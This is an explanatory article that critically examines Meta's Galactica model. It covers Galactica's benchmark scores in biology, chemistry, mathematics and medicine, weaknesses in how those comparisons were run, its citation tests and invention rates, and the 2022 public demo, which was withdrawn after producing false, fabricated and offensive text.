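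Four years after Galactica, the newest models still have trouble beating a baseline that copies the description of the nearest protein. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general language model with 8 billion parameters to predict the shapes of proteins before it answered questions about them. They scored its descriptions with BLEU-4, which measures how many of the answer's phrases of up to four words also appear in the reference. RumiFold scored 41.0 on all 4,203 test proteins, but 19.3 on the 2,063 whose descriptions did not occur in the training set. The next-best model, Prot2Text-V2, scored 39.0 overall. Copying scored 42.9 when the nearest protein was chosen using the same embeddings that Prot2Text-V2 takes as input.

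RumiFold beat copying based on its own input embeddings, which scored 33.5. An improved version that took its input from a better layer of the same protein encoder scored 42.5, but copying based on that layer scored 45.9.

In a separate test of predicting proteins' functions, RumiFold scored 0.683 and an earlier model, GO-GPT v2, scored 0.666. RumiFold lost its lead on the proteins less than 50% identical to anything in the training set, where it scored 0.508 and GO-GPT v2 scored 0.511.

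Training models to reason in words has not solved the problem either. Fan, Ma and colleagues found in *Interleaved Tool-Call Reasoning for Protein Function Understanding* that rewarding a model for correct answers on protein function mainly made it rely more on superficial keyword patterns.

Matching is still useful to a biologist who has just sequenced an elephant's proteins and wants to transfer the horse's annotations to them automatically. But search tools already do this quickly, and Galactica's results don't show that it could help with proteins that have no known relatives, where biologists most need help.

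### Molecules

The best evidence that Galactica learned something general comes from a test of naming chemicals. Chemists name molecules by a system of rules called IUPAC nomenclature. Glycine, for example, is 2-aminoacetic acid because it is acetic acid with an amino group on its second carbon atom. Taylor and colleagues gave Galactica the SMILES strings of 17,052 held-out compounds and asked for their names. A separate program converted each name back into a structure, so any correct name for the right molecule counted.

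| Parameters | Correct names | Invalid names |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.0% | 32.8% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.5% | 12.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| 30 billion | 15.4% | 9.7% |
| 120 billion | 39.2% | 9.2% |

Copying a whole name from a similar molecule would nearly always give a wrong answer, because changing a single atom changes the name. To get 39.2% right, the largest model must have learned to assemble many names from their parts. Its attention weights, which determine how much each input token contributes to a prediction, give some support for this. When it wrote "amino", it gave most weight to the nitrogen atom. Another 51.6% of its answers were valid names for the wrong molecule, so it had learned to write valid names more reliably than correct ones.

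Galactica was worse at predicting how molecules behave. MoleculeNet is a collection of benchmarks on questions such as whether a compound can pass from the blood into the brain. Its training sets were among Galactica's pretraining prompts, so these results are in-domain. The score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" compound above a randomly chosen "no" compound. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

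Across six of these benchmarks, the largest Galactica averaged 0.690, compared with 0.770 for Uni-Mol, a specialist model that receives the three-dimensional positions of the atoms. Plain averages of the published scores give a slightly wider gap, 0.695 to 0.795, and Uni-Mol was ahead on all six. A molecule's shape affects what it can bind to, and a line of characters leaves out much of that shape, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. But Uni-Mol also trained on ten times as many molecules, so the comparison doesn't show how much the atoms' positions contributed to its lead.

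Larger versions of Galactica did not reliably score higher. On a benchmark about blocking an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, the 30-billion-parameter version scored 0.727 and the 120-billion-parameter version 0.617. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023) independently compared five models on eight chemistry tasks. The general model GPT-4 came first, ahead of Galactica with its specialised training.

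A test in the appendix of the Galactica paper has an answer that follows from a simple rule. A compound's molecular weight is the sum of the weights of its atoms. Aspirin has 9 carbon atoms, 8 hydrogen atoms and 4 oxygen atoms, so its weight is

9 × 12.011 + 8 × 1.008 + 4 × 15.999 = 180.2

A molecule's weight can be calculated from its SMILES string and a periodic table. Galactica's typical error on held-out compounds (the square root of the average squared error) was 101 for the smallest model, 77 for the 30-billion-parameter version and 87 for the largest. Occasional large misses inflate this measure, but an error of 87 is almost half the weight of aspirin. Taylor and colleagues take the general fall in error as a sign that the model learned to infer properties from structures. If so, it learned a rough association between longer strings and heavier molecules, not how to add up the atoms.

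## What do Galactica's exam and mathematics scores show about reasoning?

The claim that Galactica can reason rests mainly on exam questions. Taylor and colleagues highlighted three results: 41.3% on multiple-choice mathematics, 20.4% on harder problems with written answers, and 77.6% on PubMedQA, where a model draws conclusions from medical abstracts. Each score was higher than those of the models they chose for comparison, but the test conditions were rarely the same.

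### The work token

A generator does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, which is too little to solve a long problem in one step. It does better if it writes down intermediate results, because it can use them when predicting later tokens. Researchers usually encourage this with *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems with the steps written out for the model to imitate.

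However, someone has to find a prompt that works, and its examples take up space. Solutions written by people also leave out steps they did in their heads. To average 43, 29, 51 and 13, a person might write only the total, 136, and the answer, 34. Taylor and colleagues therefore trained Galactica on solutions that spelled out more of the steps, enclosed between special markers. They call the opening marker the *work token*. When it follows a question, the model writes out its working without needing examples.

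The Galactica paper gives the example of a 35 mm needle resting on water. After the work token, the model writes out the formula for surface tension, puts in the numbers and rearranges them to F = 0.0728 × (2 × 0.035). It then writes a short Python program to do the multiplication and uses the output, 0.0051, as the force in newtons.

Running a program avoids the arithmetic slips that language models make, but the team did not switch this feature on in its tests, so Galactica did all the arithmetic itself. This probably lowered its scores. Google researchers studied 201 problems that a small mathematical model got wrong and a larger one got right, and attributed 70 of the errors to faulty calculation and 82 to faulty reasoning (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*).

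Galactica learned to use the token from 21,543 solved problems. These included 7,473 school word problems from the training set of GSM8K, 3,835 problems from a collection published with the MATH benchmark, and 9,314 that a program generated from only 50 templates by changing the numbers. The team wrote the remaining 921 by hand, based on examples from the internet, and considered them the best of the four sets.

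### Multiple-choice mathematics

The first headline score comes from MMLU, an exam introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Its 15,908 questions cover 57 subjects and come from free online sources, such as practice papers for professional exams. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

Five of the subjects are mathematical. One high-school question asks how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The solver has to convert 42 baps into 70 yaps, then 70 yaps into 40 daps. Early generative models were weak at solving problems in steps. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could recite the rule for the order of operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

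Taylor and colleagues compared Galactica with Chinchilla, a general model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind had built earlier in 2022. These are the average scores on the five subjects:

| Model | Without the work token | With the work token |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 1.3 billion parameters | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 29.2% | 28.0% |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 29.9% | 37.1% |
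| Galactica, 120 billion | 35.8% | 41.3% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 35.7% | not tested |

Without the token, the largest Galactica got 349 of the 974 questions right and Chinchilla got 348. Galactica's entire lead therefore comes from the token, and nobody tested Chinchilla with any step-by-step working. The comparison shows that Galactica with written working beats Chinchilla without it, but it doesn't show which model is better at mathematics.

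The token lowered the averages of the two smallest models in the table, probably because a longer solution has more places to go wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get five steps right 77% of the time, but at 80% per step this falls to 33%. The team also noticed in its own tests that longer working more often contained a mistake.

The published 41.3% is hard to reproduce. The largest model got 427 of 974 questions right with the token, or 43.8%, while a plain average of its five subject scores gives 40.5%. Either way, Galactica is ahead of Chinchilla by more than chance would explain. Counting questions also removes the small loss that the 6.7-billion-parameter model showed when using the token, since it got about 285 right with the token and 284 without it.

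The gains were very uneven across the five subjects. For the largest model, the number of correct answers changed like this:

| Subject | Questions | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 378 | 144 | 205 |
| High-school mathematics | 270 | 88 | 100 |
| Formal logic | 126 | 41 | 51 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 43 | 44 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 33 | 27 |

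Of the 78 extra correct answers, 61 were in elementary mathematics. Its questions resemble the school word problems among Galactica's practice examples, and they also depend heavily on doing several simple operations in order. Either could explain the gain. The token did not help in college mathematics and abstract algebra, where the difficulty lies more in finding an approach.

### Problems with written answers

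MATH is a harder test of about 12,000 middle- and high-school problems, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. One problem asks where the line parallel to y = 4x + 6 that passes through (5, 10) crosses the y-axis. The solver must see that the slope is 4, write 10 = 4 × 5 + b, and find that b, the y-intercept, is −10. The test offers no answer choices, so guessing scores close to zero.

Galactica scored 20.4% on MATH, more than twice the 8.8% of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. It reached that score with ordinary chain-of-thought examples in the prompt, and scored only 16.6% with the work token, which was meant to improve on that method. The test has 5,000 questions, so a gap of 3.8 points is far too large to be chance, and the 30-billion-parameter version showed a smaller gap in the same direction. The token did help on multiple-choice mathematics when compared with no working at all.

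PaLM was also a weak baseline, as results from Lewkowycz and colleagues show. They further trained PaLM models of three sizes on technical text, mainly mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and called the result Minerva. Taylor and colleagues included the largest Minerva in their table, but left out the two smaller ones and davinci-002, a general model from OpenAI that Lewkowycz and colleagues had also tested. The table below includes all three.

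| Model | Parameters | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 5.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% |
| Galactica, chain-of-thought | 30 billion | 12.7% |
| Minerva | 8 billion | 14.1% |
| Galactica, work token | 120 billion | 16.6% |
| davinci-002 | not given | 19.1% |
| Galactica, chain-of-thought | 120 billion | 20.4% |
| Minerva | 62 billion | 27.6% |
| Minerva | 540 billion | 33.6% |

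Taylor and colleagues stress that the 30-billion-parameter version of Galactica beat PaLM with 18 times fewer parameters. But the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored higher than that version, and the 62-billion-parameter Minerva beat the largest Galactica by 7 points at about half its size. Galactica's lead over davinci-002 is only 1.3 points, about 1.6 times the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of questions.

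The Galactica team listed Minerva under a separate heading for fine-tuned models and Galactica as a base model, which overstates the difference between them. Minerva's extra training used 38.5 billion tokens of technical text. This included no practice questions from the test's own training set, although four solved problems from that set appeared in Minerva's prompt. Galactica's corpus included the 21,543 worked problems and 35 billion tokens from the archive of physics, mathematics and computer science papers that supplied about half of Minerva's extra training text.

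Minerva improved further with *majority voting*, in which it solved each problem many times and gave its most common answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually only one correct answer. With 64 attempts per problem, the largest Minerva's score rose from 33.6% to 50.3%. Galactica's team didn't report a score with voting, so 33.6% is the fairer comparison with Galactica's 20.4%.

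A MATH score counts only final answers, so a model can get credit for a correct answer it reached through bad reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked how often this happened by reading the 62-billion-parameter Minerva's solutions to 100 problems. They estimated that 8% of its correct answers came with wrong or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest level. So the scores slightly overstate how often a model reasons correctly, especially on the hardest problems. Galactica's paper contains no such check.

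MATH contains no science. To test scientific reasoning, the Google team behind Minerva collected 272 undergraduate problems from MIT's free online courses, in subjects such as solid-state chemistry and special relativity. Most need several steps, and each has a numerical or symbolic answer that a program can check. The largest Minerva solved 17.6% of them, or 30.8% with majority voting over sampled answers, and davinci-002 solved 14.8%. These problems are closer than MATH to what Galactica was built for, but its training text included 25,640 documents from the same MIT collection, so the problems would have needed careful filtering to test it fairly.

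### Unequal conditions

The rival models had an advantage in the main comparisons on MMLU because they received five solved questions before each test question, while Galactica received none. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on the whole exam without examples and 43.9% with them.

Galactica's practice questions, by contrast, gave it an advantage. None came from MMLU, but many were multiple-choice, so it had already been trained on the format. Such practice can raise scores substantially. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on other sets of questions. It scored 48.9% on MMLU, above GPT-3's 43.9%, with about a sixteenth as many parameters. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison shows the effect of practice only roughly, but it suggests that Galactica's practice could have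 made up for its lack of examples.

Galactica's large leads over OPT and BLOOM on MMLU are little evidence of which model knows more science. The scores of OPT and BLOOM, both open general models, are close to the 25% expected from guessing on many subjects and far below it on some. Both scored 0.0% on the 108 jurisprudence questions. Guessing would produce a zero there about three times in a hundred trillion. BLOOM also scored 6.0% on college computer science. Scores like these suggest a fault in how the test was run, such as a prompt that the models could not handle.

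### Science subjects

Taylor and colleagues also report results on science questions without the work token. Their main table includes 19 MMLU subjects, all out-of-domain, meaning that Galactica had not practised on a training set for them. Galactica has the higher score in seven and Chinchilla in twelve. Converting the percentages into numbers of correct answers shows how narrow most of the seven leads are:

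| Subject | Questions | Galactica | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school computer science | 100 | 70 | 58 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 43 | 32 |
| Econometrics | 114 | 48 | 44 |
| High-school mathematics | 270 | 88 | 86 |
| Abstract algebra (30-billion-parameter version) | 100 | 33 | 31 |
| Electrical engineering | 145 | 91 | 90 |
| Medical genetics (30-billion-parameter version) | 100 | 70 | 69 |
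| **All 19 subjects** | **3,023** | **1,459** | **1,579** |

Five of Galactica's seven leads are by four questions or fewer. In two subjects, the team used the smaller Galactica's score because it was higher than the largest model's. Choosing the better score after seeing the results favours Galactica, although only by a few questions here.

The figures for abstract algebra are also inconsistent. A note to the science table gives the largest model's score as 27.0%, while the mathematics table gives 33.0% without the work token and 27.0% with it. The science results are supposed to exclude the token, so the 27.0% probably came from the wrong set of runs. If the correct score is 33.0%, the largest model beat Chinchilla without relying on the smaller model's score.

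Across all 19 subjects, Chinchilla answered 52.2% of the questions correctly and Galactica 48.3%. The gap of 120 questions is about three times what chance would typically produce, so Chinchilla was better at these questions, with fewer parameters and a general training corpus. Compared with Gopher, an older DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, Galactica scored higher in nine subjects, the same in three and lower in seven.

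The choice of subjects for the main table favoured Galactica too. An appendix lists 37 more subjects under the social sciences and other fields, and Chinchilla leads in every one. Several are scientific, including conceptual physics, where Chinchilla scored 67.2% and Galactica 50.6%, and anatomy, where Chinchilla scored 70.4% and Galactica 58.5%.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that Galactica lagged on high-school subjects because its corpus consisted mostly of research papers, which assume school-level knowledge. This would explain why it trailed by 11 points in high-school biology and 18 in high-school statistics, but it also trailed by 11 in college biology and 5 in college chemistry. Most questions in these subjects can be answered from memory, so even a clear lead would have shown more about what a model knows than about how it reasons.

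### How much a hundred questions can show

The 11-point lead in college mathematics is one of Galactica's best results against Chinchilla. A useful check is to calculate how likely such a lead would be if the two models were equally good.

The questions in a test are a sample of all the questions that the examiners could have asked, so a different sample would give a different score. The typical size of this variation is the *standard error*. For a model that gets a proportion p of n questions right, it is:

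standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For Galactica, this is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 100), or about 5.0 percentage points. For Chinchilla, it is √(0.32 × 0.68 / 100), or about 4.7. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

√(5.0² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.8 points

The 11-point lead is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. Researchers usually want about 2 before they treat a difference as more than chance. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in ten, so we would expect about two among 19 subjects.

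This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, but both models answered the same hundred. A *paired* comparison, made question by question, can be more precise because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Suppose both models answered the same 30 questions correctly, Galactica alone answered another 13 and Chinchilla alone another 2. The scores would still be 43 and 32, but the lead would be about 3 standard errors. If the models got the same questions right less often, it would be closer to 1.6. Finding the actual figure requires both models' answers to individual questions, and the published table doesn't include Chinchilla's.

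*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing a standard error with every score, and question-by-question differences when comparing models. A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs, which adds noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a model that gets half of a 164-question test right has a standard error of 4 points. Averaging several runs in a paired comparison reduces the error to 1 or 2 points. Researchers still mostly report scores without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations.

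The sampling problem is much worse in an appendix to Galactica's paper, which compares the work token with PaLM's chain-of-thought prompting on 16 MMLU subjects. The comparison uses the small set of questions that the exam's designers set aside for tuning models, which has between 8 and 41 questions for most subjects. College chemistry has 8, so one answer moves the score by 12.5 points. In college mathematics, the largest Galactica got 2 of 11 questions right (18%), but it scored 44% on the 100 questions of the full test.

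Over all 261 questions, the 30-billion-parameter Galactica scored 35.9%, the largest Galactica 42.4%, and PaLM 19.1%. That is enough questions to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between Galactica and PaLM. PaLM may have scored below the 25% expected from guessing because its chain-of-thought answers often failed to name one of the four options. Taylor and colleagues report that both models scored lower with written reasoning than when answering directly, though the drop was smaller for Galactica. The comparison therefore shows which model's scores fell less when it wrote out its reasoning.

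Ross Taylor, Galactica's lead author, nevertheless repeated the comparison in a 2026 conference talk. According to AI Engineer (2026), the conference's organiser, he recalled a score of roughly 36% for the 30-billion-parameter Galactica against 19% for PaLM. He did not name the test, but the figures match those in this appendix.

### Conclusions from medical abstracts

Of the exams used to test Galactica, PubMedQA comes closest to testing whether a model can draw a conclusion from evidence it is given, because it leaves out each abstract's own conclusion. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the question is whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. The correct answer is "yes", because the abstract reports that 16% of the patients on statins developed the disorder, compared with 33% of the others (p = 0.005).

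The test set has 500 questions. These are the main scores on it:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 55.2% |
| BioBERT, the best model in the original paper | 68.1% |
| OPT, zero-shot | 70.2% |
| Best fine-tuned model before Galactica | 72.2% |
| BLOOM, zero-shot | 73.6% |
| Galactica | 77.6% |
| One person, without the conclusion | 78.0% |

Galactica got 388 questions right, two fewer than the M.D. candidate whose 78.0% was used as the human score. This is a good result, but Jin and colleagues treat 78.0% as a minimum for people, since several annotators working together usually do better than one. An annotator who could read the conclusions scored 90.4%.

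Galactica leads BLOOM on PubMedQA by 4 points, or 20 questions, which is about 1.5 standard errors. The result is also in-domain for Galactica, because its pretraining text included 495 PubMedQA questions with their answers, while BLOOM had no examples.

Those examples could teach a model the labelling rules as well as the format, and nobody could guess the rules from the question. Jin and colleagues told annotators to answer "yes" if the study found a significant difference between its groups, even if many patients did not benefit. They reserved "maybe" for cases such as a paper that asks about several treatments and finds that only some work, though they note that "maybe" could, strictly speaking, be the answer to most research questions. A model trained on 495 labelled examples could learn these conventions, whereas BLOOM had to infer them from the prompt. This could easily explain the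 4-point gap, even if the two models weigh evidence equally well.

Both models still scored well above the 55.2% for always answering "yes", so they were using something in the questions or abstracts, though perhaps not the numbers. Most of the abstracts, like the one on statins, state in words that a difference was significant, and a model can often answer correctly by finding that phrase. Jin and colleagues found that 57.5% of the questions they analysed involved comparing groups, but did not publish separate scores for abstracts with and without such phrases. A separate score for Galactica on the abstracts that give only numbers would have been much better evidence of reasoning than its overall 77.6%.

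Galactica's other medical results test reasoning less directly. It scored 52.9% on MedMCQA, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier model. According to *SEMA-RAG* (2026), the questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and test both memorised facts and the ability to apply them to patients. Galactica had been trained heavily on questions from the same source, so its higher score is hard to attribute to its scientific corpus. On MedQA-USMLE, which it had not been trained on, it scored 44.4%, just below the best fine-tuned model's 44.6%.

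### Searching for leaked questions

Taylor and colleagues also checked MMLU for data leakage, following a method from the GPT-3 paper. They searched the training text for any run of 13 consecutive words (a *13-gram*) that also appeared in a test question, then removed the matching questions and recalculated the scores.

The search removed about 250 of roughly 14,000 questions. Three history subjects accounted for 188 of them, probably because history questions often quote documents that are available elsewhere. Only 33 of the 3,023 questions in the science table matched. The scores hardly moved, and only three subjects changed by more than a point:

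| Subject | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 100 | 95 | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| Machine learning | 112 | 104 | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| High-school European history | 165 | 133 | 67.3% | 66.2% |

In college mathematics, Galactica answered 43 questions correctly both before and after the five matching questions were removed, so it had got all five wrong. Memorisation would have led to correct answers. The check is good evidence that word-for-word copies of MMLU questions did not inflate its scores.

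The check for matching runs of 13 words cannot detect reworded questions. One MMLU question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100. A web page that asked readers to count the whole numbers from 25 to 100 inclusive would have the same answer, 76, but no matching run of 13 words. Translations and worked solutions that don't repeat the question would also go undetected. The questions came from free websites, so reworded versions probably exist.

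Training on reworded copies of test questions can raise scores greatly. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), researchers deliberately trained models on rephrased test questions, and the models matched GPT-4 on MMLU and GSM8K. Searching for matching runs of words also produces false alarms, because two unrelated multiple-choice questions can share a long run of text if their answer options are laid out in the same way.

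Changing the test questions is one way to check for memorisation without finding every copy in the training text. Lewkowycz and colleagues took twenty MATH problems that Minerva had solved and altered either the wording or the numbers. If Minerva had memorised the originals, its accuracy should have fallen on the new versions, but accuracy was not clearly higher on the originals. They also searched the training text for 100 problems that the model solved with high confidence, and found none of them in the 250 closest matches. Twenty problems is a small sample, but altering them could have revealed memorised solutions that a 13-gram search would miss.

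Taylor and colleagues published leakage results only for MMLU. The missing results matter most for PubMedQA, because its questions and evidence come from PubMed abstracts, and Galactica's corpus contained 21 million of these, including their conclusions. Many of the 500 test abstracts were probably among them. Galactica may not have memorized most of them, since training covered the corpus only about four times, but any question whose conclusion it had memorized would test recall instead of reasoning.

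A variant of the test could show whether Galactica relied on the abstracts or on what it already knew. *SEMA-RAG* uses the same 500 PubMedQA questions without the abstracts, so that a system has to search for evidence itself. Galactica could have answered this version without a search tool. A score close to 55.2% would suggest that it needed the abstracts, and a score close to 77.6% that it already knew most of the answers.

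## Why did Galactica's demo fail after good benchmark results?

Every exam question has a known right answer, but users of the public demo could ask Galactica for anything. On 15 November 2022, Meta opened a website where anyone could type a prompt and get a literature review, an encyclopedia article or lecture notes. The company closed the site two days later, after scientists had posted many examples on social media of Galactica's false statements and references to papers that do not exist.

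The invented references are surprising, because Taylor and colleagues had tested citation closely and reported some of their strongest results on it.

### The citation tests

In Galactica's training text, each citation appears as the cited paper's title and first author between two special markers. Given the words "In this paper we use ResNet method" and the opening marker, the model should write "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition, He" from memory.

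Taylor and colleagues built three tests. One pairs 644 machine learning methods and datasets with the papers that introduced them. Another does the same for 110 concepts from other fields, such as the Breit–Wigner distribution in physics. The third has 1,869 passages from held-out papers. Each passage stops where a citation appeared, and the model has to name the cited paper.

The team compared Galactica with three search systems. One matched keywords in each paper's title, its abstract and the sentences in which other papers cite it. The other two compared embeddings, as SPECTER does, and the team fine-tuned one of these on 10 million pairs of passages and cited papers. The table gives the percentage of correct citations:

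| Method | Machine learning concepts | Other concepts | Passages from papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 1.3 billion parameters | 18.5 | 45.5 | 15.9 |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0 | 60.0 | 23.0 |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 44.7 | 66.4 | 31.5 |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9 | 69.1 | 36.6 |
| Keyword search | 30.9 | 17.3 | 5.3 |
| Embedding search | 16.4 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Embedding search, fine-tuned | 27.6 | 11.8 | 8.2 |

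The largest Galactica easily won all three tests, probably in part because of how search systems work. The title of the paper that introduced ResNet doesn't contain the word "ResNet", and many later papers use the word more often, so a keyword search can easily rank one of those first. Galactica's training text contained many sentences in which "ResNet" came just before the right citation. The tests therefore measure recall, which the model was good at.

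Search systems return only papers that exist, an advantage these scores don't measure. A wrong answer from Galactica could be a real but irrelevant paper or a made-up one, and the accuracy score counts both as equally wrong. Of the three tests, the one that uses passages from papers is closest to what a scientist would want from such a tool. The largest model got 63.4% of that test wrong, and Taylor and colleagues do not report how many of those answers were made-up papers.

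The Galactica paper tested whether the model favoured famous papers. For each passage, it counted how often the corpus cites the correct paper and how often the corpus cites the paper the model named. It then compared the two sets of counts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of the correct papers had fewer than 50 citations but only 25% of the papers the model named did, the gap at that point would be 15 percentage points. The distance shrank as the model grew, but even the largest version still leaned towards popular papers.

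This mattered to the team because they planned to let people prompt Galactica for references while writing papers, and they didn't want it to send yet more citations to the papers that already had the most. Ross Taylor, the lead author, later told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that they had an agreement with Overleaf, a website for writing scientific papers.

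### How often the model invented a paper

The figures on invented papers are in an appendix, in an experiment about format. The team trained two models with 6.7 billion parameters. One wrote citations as titles and the other as alphanumeric codes, with a code for each paper. Both had to cite the papers that introduced 1,705 machine learning methods and 4,735 datasets. The team sorted the results by how often the corpus cites each paper. These are the percentages for the model that wrote titles:

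| Citations in the corpus | Methods: correct | Methods: invented | Datasets: correct | Datasets: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 54.5 | 1.4 | 62.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 30.4 | 38.6 | 5.0 | 59.2 |
| 5 to 9 | 36.3 | 29.5 | 15.4 | 49.7 |
| 10 to 24 | 43.0 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 36.8 |
| 25 to 49 | 53.4 | 8.7 | 44.6 | 27.4 |
| 50 to 99 | 64.8 | 9.9 | 58.6 | 17.7 |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6 | 8.3 | 65.5 | 6.7 |
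| 500 or more | 78.6 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 6.1 |

The rest of the answers were wrong in other ways, mostly by naming a real paper that was not the right one.

For methods that its corpus cites once, Galactica invented a paper more than half the time. It invented none for methods cited at least 500 times, but that group seems to contain only 14 answers, because its results, 78.6% correct and 21.4% wrong, match 11 and 3 out of 14. If the true rate of invention were 10%, a group of 14 answers would still contain no invented papers about one time in four.

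Galactica's training explains the clear trend across the table. During training, the model saw a citation that occurs once in its corpus only about four times, which is enough to learn what titles in a field sound like but often too little to learn one title exactly. Andrew Ng (2022) points out in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* that training rewards a model for producing likely text, and a made-up fact can be very likely text.

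A single accuracy score doesn't show this, because it depends on which papers are in the test. Suppose a test asks about 100 methods. If the corpus cites 80 of them between 100 and 499 times and the other 20 only once, the rates in the table give 54 correct citations and 18 invented ones. If the proportions are reversed, the same model gets 24 right and invents 45. Tests built from named concepts tend to resemble the first mixture, since a concept usually gets a widely used name only after many people have cited it. But scientists need help finding work that few others have cited, and rarely need it for papers as well known as the ResNet paper.

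Taylor and colleagues had Galactica cite papers by title rather than by code because titles were more accurate, though they noted that titles also led to more invented citations in smaller models. For methods cited once, the model that wrote titles got 13.8% of its citations right and invented 54.5%. The model that wrote codes got 1.8% right and invented 3.5%, and nearly all its other answers were codes of real but wrong papers. The team did not publish invention rates for the 120-billion-parameter version, which were probably lower.

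### A low score for truthfulness

The paper's main test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. Many people get these questions wrong because of common misconceptions. In the version that Taylor and colleagues used, the model picks the one true answer from a list.

The largest Galactica model scored 26%, ahead of OPT at 21% and BLOOM at 19%. Most questions have four or five options, so guessing scores between 20% and 25%. The three smallest Galactica models all scored 19%, so a nearly 1,000-fold increase in size from the smallest to the largest raised the score by 7 points. On the equations test, the same increase raised the score from 0.5% to 68.2%.

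Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the score was low and concluded that bad training data can't be the only reason language models do poorly on this test, since they had selected their corpus carefully. The result, published with the model, was a clear warning that learning from scientific papers had not made it reliable.

### Three days online

Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked the demo about subjects he knew. He wrote that every answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Vice reported that some of the demo's citations credited real researchers with papers that don't exist. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus judged that 85% of the demo's encyclopedia article about him was false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

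Other mistakes were easier to spot. When asked whether vaccines cause autism, Galactica answered no, then yes, then no again, according to a CNET example cited in The News' *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier*. Galactica also wrote articles on absurd topics when some users asked for them. MIT Technology Review reported one on the history of bears in space, and Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) described another about a fictional paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

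Subtle errors were more worrying for scientists, and one appears in the samples that Taylor and colleagues chose to print. In a survey of self-supervised learning, Galactica dated Rich Caruana's work on multi-task learning to 2017. His well-known paper on it came out in 1997, but only a reader who knows the field would notice the error.

Galactica did better on topics that its corpus covers thoroughly, such as those that come up constantly in machine learning papers. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog asked it for an encyclopedia article on word embeddings and posted the result, which was mostly sound but called itself "this paper". The Galactica paper also includes a sample article about the attention mechanism used in language models, with the correct formula and two real references.

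The demo also produced racist text, even though Galactica had scored better than its rivals on tests of bias. One of these tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair more stereotyped than the other. A model with no preference would favour the more stereotyped sentence half the time. Galactica favoured it 60.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3 and 69.5% for OPT. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* reported that when a user asked about linguistic prejudice, the demo generated the claim that Black people have no language of their own.

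Galactica could do well on benchmarks and still fail in its demo because the two required different things of it. Taylor and colleagues also tested for toxic language by having the model continue 5,000 prompts, but each continuation was only 20 tokens long, or about 15 words. Demo users asked for whole articles, and some chose subjects that would embarrass Meta.

The demo's filter blocked some requests it should have allowed. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned no results. AIDS, at least, is a major subject of medical research. Taylor told Lambert that the team had added a list of blocked words to prevent offensive output, and that the list itself caused a backlash.

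### Why it would write about bears in space

Galactica was a *base model*, meaning it was trained only to continue text. Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it to the public, partly so that it refuses some requests. Galactica's pretraining text included practice questions, but nothing in its training rewarded it for replying that a subject does not exist.

In Lambert's example, Galactica would fail when asked directly for a poem about a sad goldfish, but it wrote a good one when the same request looked like a document heading. A heading about bears in space works the same way. In the scientific corpus, an article on the subject nearly always follows a heading, so an article is the most likely continuation.

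A setting called *temperature* made the invented citations worse. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token. At a higher temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws a token at random using these new probabilities. Suppose the next word of a title has three candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the most probable is correct. At the demo's temperature of 0.7, these become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The model would write the wrong word about three times in ten, and one wrong word can be enough to start a title that doesn't exist.

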